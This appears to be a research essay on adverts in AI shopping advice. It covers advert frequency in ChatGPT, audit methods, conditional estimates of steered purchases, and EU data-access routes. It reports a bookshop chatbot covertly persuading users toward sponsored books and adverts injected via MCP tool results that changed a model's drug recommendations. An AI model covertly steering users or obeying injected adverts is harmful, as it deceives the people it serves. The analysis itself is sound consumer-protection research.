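In 2025 OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites their study for the figure that roughly 2% of conversations are requests for advice. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If each user had only one conversation a week, 2% would be 14 million requests for advice a week, and many people have more conversations than that.

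The 2% may now be too low, because OpenAI has since added shopping features. ChatGPT also has many users outside the US. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

Surveys produce much higher figures. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. These figures are compatible with the OpenAI study's 2%, because surveys count people and that study counted uses. Someone who asks for homework help every day and asks about a washing machine once a year counts as a user of product advice in a survey, but adds very little to the 2%.

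### How often adverts appear

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in the US on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In August it extended them to 31 European markets.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Emma Lurie and others, was the first detailed study of adverts in ChatGPT. The researchers set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 adverts in more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than three per 100, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the study, report that adverts were more common in sessions with requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of them. That figure measures how often adverts appeared, not how many answers advertisers influenced, and the adverts in the study were clearly separate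 from the answers.

Accounts that simulated people from poorer neighbourhoods saw more adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher had less than half the odds. The study found no significant relationship with race, but its sample was too small to rule one out. The study also could not explain the income pattern, which might reflect advertisers' choices or the simulated conversations themselves.

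Companies that sell marketing tools have published other rates. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* covers 12 categories of request, of which home and garden had the most adverts. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers only commercial requests. For *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, Evertune ran almost 4,000 prompts a day for four weeks, some with phrases such as "where to buy" and "under $300".

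| Requests | Share with an advert |
|---|---|
| Product recommendations (Lurie and others) | 10–14% of sessions |
| Games (Evertune) | 6.7% |
| Home and garden (Evertune) | 17.8% |
| Commercial requests in 20 niches (SE Ranking) | 26% |
| Requests worded like a shopper's (Evertune) | 72% |

The rates differ mainly because the requests differ. A person who asks where to buy secateurs for under $30 will probably see an advert, while one who asks how to prune a rose may not. Estimating how often users see adverts therefore requires knowing the mix of requests that real users make, and only the company has that data.

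### Whether adverts influence the answers

OpenAI (2026) wrote that "ChatGPT’s answers remain independent and unbiased" when it announced plans to expand its trial of adverts beyond the US. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the documented policies of the main AI companies as of May 2026. OpenAI sells advertising space by auction and chooses adverts mainly for their relevance to the conversation. It labels them and places them below the response. Microsoft also keeps adverts separate from the answer. Anthropic says that it will keep Claude free of adverts and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

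These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and there is little outside evidence. SE Ranking found that in 96.4% of placements, the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer. This is some evidence that advertisers aren't paying to influence answers, but an answer can favour a brand without citing its website. The advertisers in the other 3.6% may have been cited because they were relevant. A stronger test would compare how often ChatGPT names a brand before and after it starts to advertise, using similar brands that don't advertise as a control.

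Adverts can also reach a model without the AI company's involvement. Many assistants use outside tools through MCP servers, programs that pass information to the model in a standard format. According to *Ads for Agents* (2026), some of these servers put adverts in the results that the model reads. In the Mount Sinai experiment, adverts in the model's input changed which drugs it recommended. Adverts in tool results could also change a model's answers, but their presence alone does not show that they did.

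### A conditional estimate

Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant for product advice, and that in 10% of those sessions it persuades as hard as the bookshop chatbot did. Persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to the share choosing a sponsored book, compared with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.344 ≈ 34

About 34 more choices would therefore go to sponsors. The standard errors in the bookshop experiment imply a range of about 28 to 41.

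Everyone in the bookshop had to choose a book, whereas most shoppers who ask a question leave without buying. At the retailer that Fang and colleagues studied, 7.3% of customers who asked its chatbot a question then bought something. At that rate, the 34 changed choices would lead to two or three changed purchases. Under the same assumptions, 14 million requests a week would lead to about 480,000 changed choices, or 35,000 changed purchases.

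The weakest assumption is the 10%. Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed shopping assistant has instructions like those in the bookshop, so the true figure could be zero. Such instructions would also be hard to detect from outside, since most people in the bookshop noticed nothing and companies do not usually publish their products' full instructions. The 10% is unrelated to the 10–14% of sessions with an advert, because an advert below an answer is not an instruction to the model.

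Companies' policies could also change. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now testing adverts in chat had previously called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026.

The estimate also depends on what people would use instead. Someone who stops using an assistant will probably go back to a search engine, which also shows adverts. Search Engine Land reports that adverts appear for 25.9% of commercial requests in ChatGPT and 29.5% in Google's AI Mode, so a shopper who switches between them sees adverts about as often. If real search adverts steer people more effectively than the search page in the bookshop experiment did, the extra harm from a chatbot is smaller than that experiment suggests.

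ChatGPT's current adverts seem to sell less than search adverts. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reports that shops earned $0.89 per visit from a ChatGPT advert and $2.45 per visit from a Google search advert. Most advertisers made no sales from their ChatGPT adverts, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* The gap may partly reflect who clicks, since people who search for a product may be closer to buying it.

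Rijo calculates that a click on a ChatGPT advert would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's rate of return, but one known account paid $1.72. Advertisers who overpay by that much will want either lower prices or adverts that sell more. Demand for adverts that sell more would create an incentive to separate adverts from answers less strictly.

### What a changed choice costs

A changed choice harms the shopper only if the sponsored product is worse value than the one they would otherwise have bought:

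loss = (value − price of the item they would have bought) − (value − price of the item they bought)

Suppose a shopper would have paid £20 for secateurs worth £30 to her, but the assistant steers her to a sponsored £24 pair worth £31 to her. She gains £7 instead of £10, so she loses £3. If all 34 changed choices were purchases with the same loss, the total would be £102, or about 10p for each of the 1,000 sessions. If the sponsored pair cost the same and were just as good, she would lose nothing, and if it suited her better she would gain, though another seller may still have lost a sale.

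The bookshop experiment does not measure this loss, because a choice between a book and a dollar is too rough to detect a loss of 50 cents. A better experiment would ask each person what they would pay for the sponsored item and for the best alternative before telling them which one is sponsored.

There is also no figure for how long the effects last. Changes in political opinion mostly faded within months, but the shopping experiments did not measure whether people steered to a brand bought it again.

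*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. This rate does not show whether shoppers are hard to steer unless we also know how many products each person saw. A shopper who looks at five suggested pairs of secateurs and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions and still followed the assistant's advice. The report's summary attributes the figure only to "new research", and it cannot be included in the estimate without the original method.

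Reducing the 34 choices by six-tenths would also be wrong, because the bookshop figure already accounts for readers who turned down the sponsored books.

### Severe harm to a few

An average loss of 30p among a million users could mean that each person lost 30p, or that 100 people each lost £3,000 on a bad loan and everyone else lost nothing. The total loss is the same, but the second outcome is much worse, because losing £3,000 can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

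Small experiments are also unlikely to find rare harms. If a type of advice seriously harms 1 in 10,000 people, an experiment with 2,000 participants has about an 18% chance of including at least one person who is harmed. It would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance. Yet at 14 million requests a week, the same rate would mean 1,400 victims a week. Standard benchmarks can miss harm to a small share of users even with plenty of data, as they did with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings.

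The largest losses are likely to involve money and health, because a bad loan or treatment can do lasting damage, while a bad pair of secateurs costs a buyer only about £20. Adverts are now common in both areas. SE Ranking found them on 28.7% of healthcare requests in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. One financial comparison site, BestMoney, accounted for at least 13.6% of all the ChatGPT adverts in SE Ranking's data. This is not evidence that the adverts harmed anyone, and some may have led people to a cheaper loan.

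The harm depends on how vulnerable the user is as well as on the product. A letter from Senator Markey's office in the US warns that companies could promote products when users are emotionally vulnerable and exploit their attachment to a chatbot. The simulated accounts of poorer users saw more adverts. If real users follow the same pattern, those who see the most adverts may be the least able to afford a bad purchase.

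Researchers should therefore report how many people lose more than a set amount, and give separate results for groups such as people in debt. They could also go through complaints to banks and consumer organisations and ask what advice each person had received. Doctors use a similar method to find rare side effects that drug trials were too small to detect. Researchers cannot calculate the rate of harm from complaints alone, because many victims never complain or do not know that an assistant misled them.

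### What shoppers see

Researchers don't need a company's cooperation to measure some of what assistants tell shoppers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 117 questions about physical products, taken from records of real conversations with chatbots. They asked each question three times on the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, the developer versions of both, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview. This produced 1,536 responses.

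The first three rows below cover the 700 answers from consumer products that named at least one product or brand. Product overlap between two answers is the share of products named in either answer that appear in both.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
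| Product overlap when asked again | 18% | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT tended to present its advice as a personal choice, with phrases such as "my pick right now is". Its choices were also the least stable. Its answers overlapped with each other by 18%, which means that two lists of five products would share only one or two. They differed from each other about as much as they differed from those from AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

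Unstable advice can still be good, since there may be several good phones. But a shopper who reads "my pick" might reasonably assume that the assistant compared the options and would make the same choice an hour later. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human-like chatbots can make people more trusting and more inclined to buy. They did not test whether the first-person wording in their own data had that effect, so the estimate should include this wording only as a possible influence on the change in choice.

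Because the answers vary, researchers testing for bias need to repeat each question many times to measure how often shoppers see a particular brand or source. A single answer that omits a small brand is weak evidence of bias, because the brand may appear next time. The websites shown with the answers also changed. For ChatGPT, the average number of different websites per question rose from 2.7 after one request to 5.6 after three.

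### Audits through developer interfaces

Most earlier research on AI product advice used an application programming interface (API), through which software developers send requests to a model. An API lets researchers choose the model and send thousands of questions cheaply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether the API's responses match those consumers see by sending each question to the consumer version and then, within a third of a second, to the API.

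On average, the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed as sources, and those of Gemini shared 14.8%. The paper does not report how far the recommended products differed. Some of the difference in sources is ordinary variation. When the researchers asked the consumer version the same question twice, the two answers shared only 26.0% of their websites for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The overlap between the API and consumer versions was about half of that, so the versions do differ, but by less than the 12.0% figure suggests.

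The kinds of source also differed. Manufacturers' websites appeared more often in responses from the ChatGPT API, and technology magazines more often in those from the consumer version. An API audit could therefore overstate how much a company's own website contributes to the advice shoppers get. With Gemini, YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear through the API.

The cause is unclear, partly because the consumer version of ChatGPT did not show which model it was using. The researchers used a Dutch location and were not logged in, so their results may not match what someone with years of saved conversations would see. They also recovered an AI Overview in only 38% of searches.

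This weakens some kinds of API research more than others. If an audit reports that an engine named a brand in 20% of answers, the percentage may well be different in the consumer product. An experiment that changes only the brand name on a page, or only a student's income, still shows how the model responds to that change, although the size of the effect could differ in the consumer product. API audits cannot test whether ChatGPT's adverts affect its answers, because the adverts are shown only to people on the Free and Go plans.

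### Who could obtain better data

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services (Commission announcement IP/26/1772). The designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive it, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, so those duties have not yet produced any data.

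The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, these include risks to consumers who buy online. The company must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services that show adverts to keep a public archive of them. Researchers could use the archive to find out when a brand started advertising, then check whether ChatGPT began to recommend it more often.

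Access to internal data could help with the first two factors in the estimate. OpenAI knows how many people ask for product advice, what instructions its assistant receives and which answers had adverts below them. To get such data, researchers must show that their project concerns systemic risks, and a company can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets. OpenAI might argue that its assistant's instructions are a trade secret. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

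Consumer-protection law is a second route. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The bookshop experiment measured a similar change in choice. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the directive does not require significant harm. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has warned about "blurred" advertising, which people cannot easily recognise as advertising. Authorities can demand internal documents when they open an investigation, but they usually need grounds for suspicion first, and the documents may never become public.

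Companies could get the best data fastest by running experiments. OpenAI could withhold adverts from a random group of users and compare how often each group's answers name an advertiser. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, it would need roughly 15,000 answers per group, a tiny fraction of a week's requests. Companies could use the same design to test whether first-person recommendations change what people choose. Companies have an interest in publishing only reassuring results, so an outside auditor should see the plan in advance and receive all the results.

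Even OpenAI may not have all the data needed to measure the loss per changed choice. It has the conversations, while shops usually have the records of purchases, payments and returns. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and cannot see users' chats. That protects users' privacy, but it also means a shop cannot tell whether a customer who returned a product had bought it on ChatGPT's advice. An auditor could link the two sets of records for people who agree to it, though they may differ from those who refuse.
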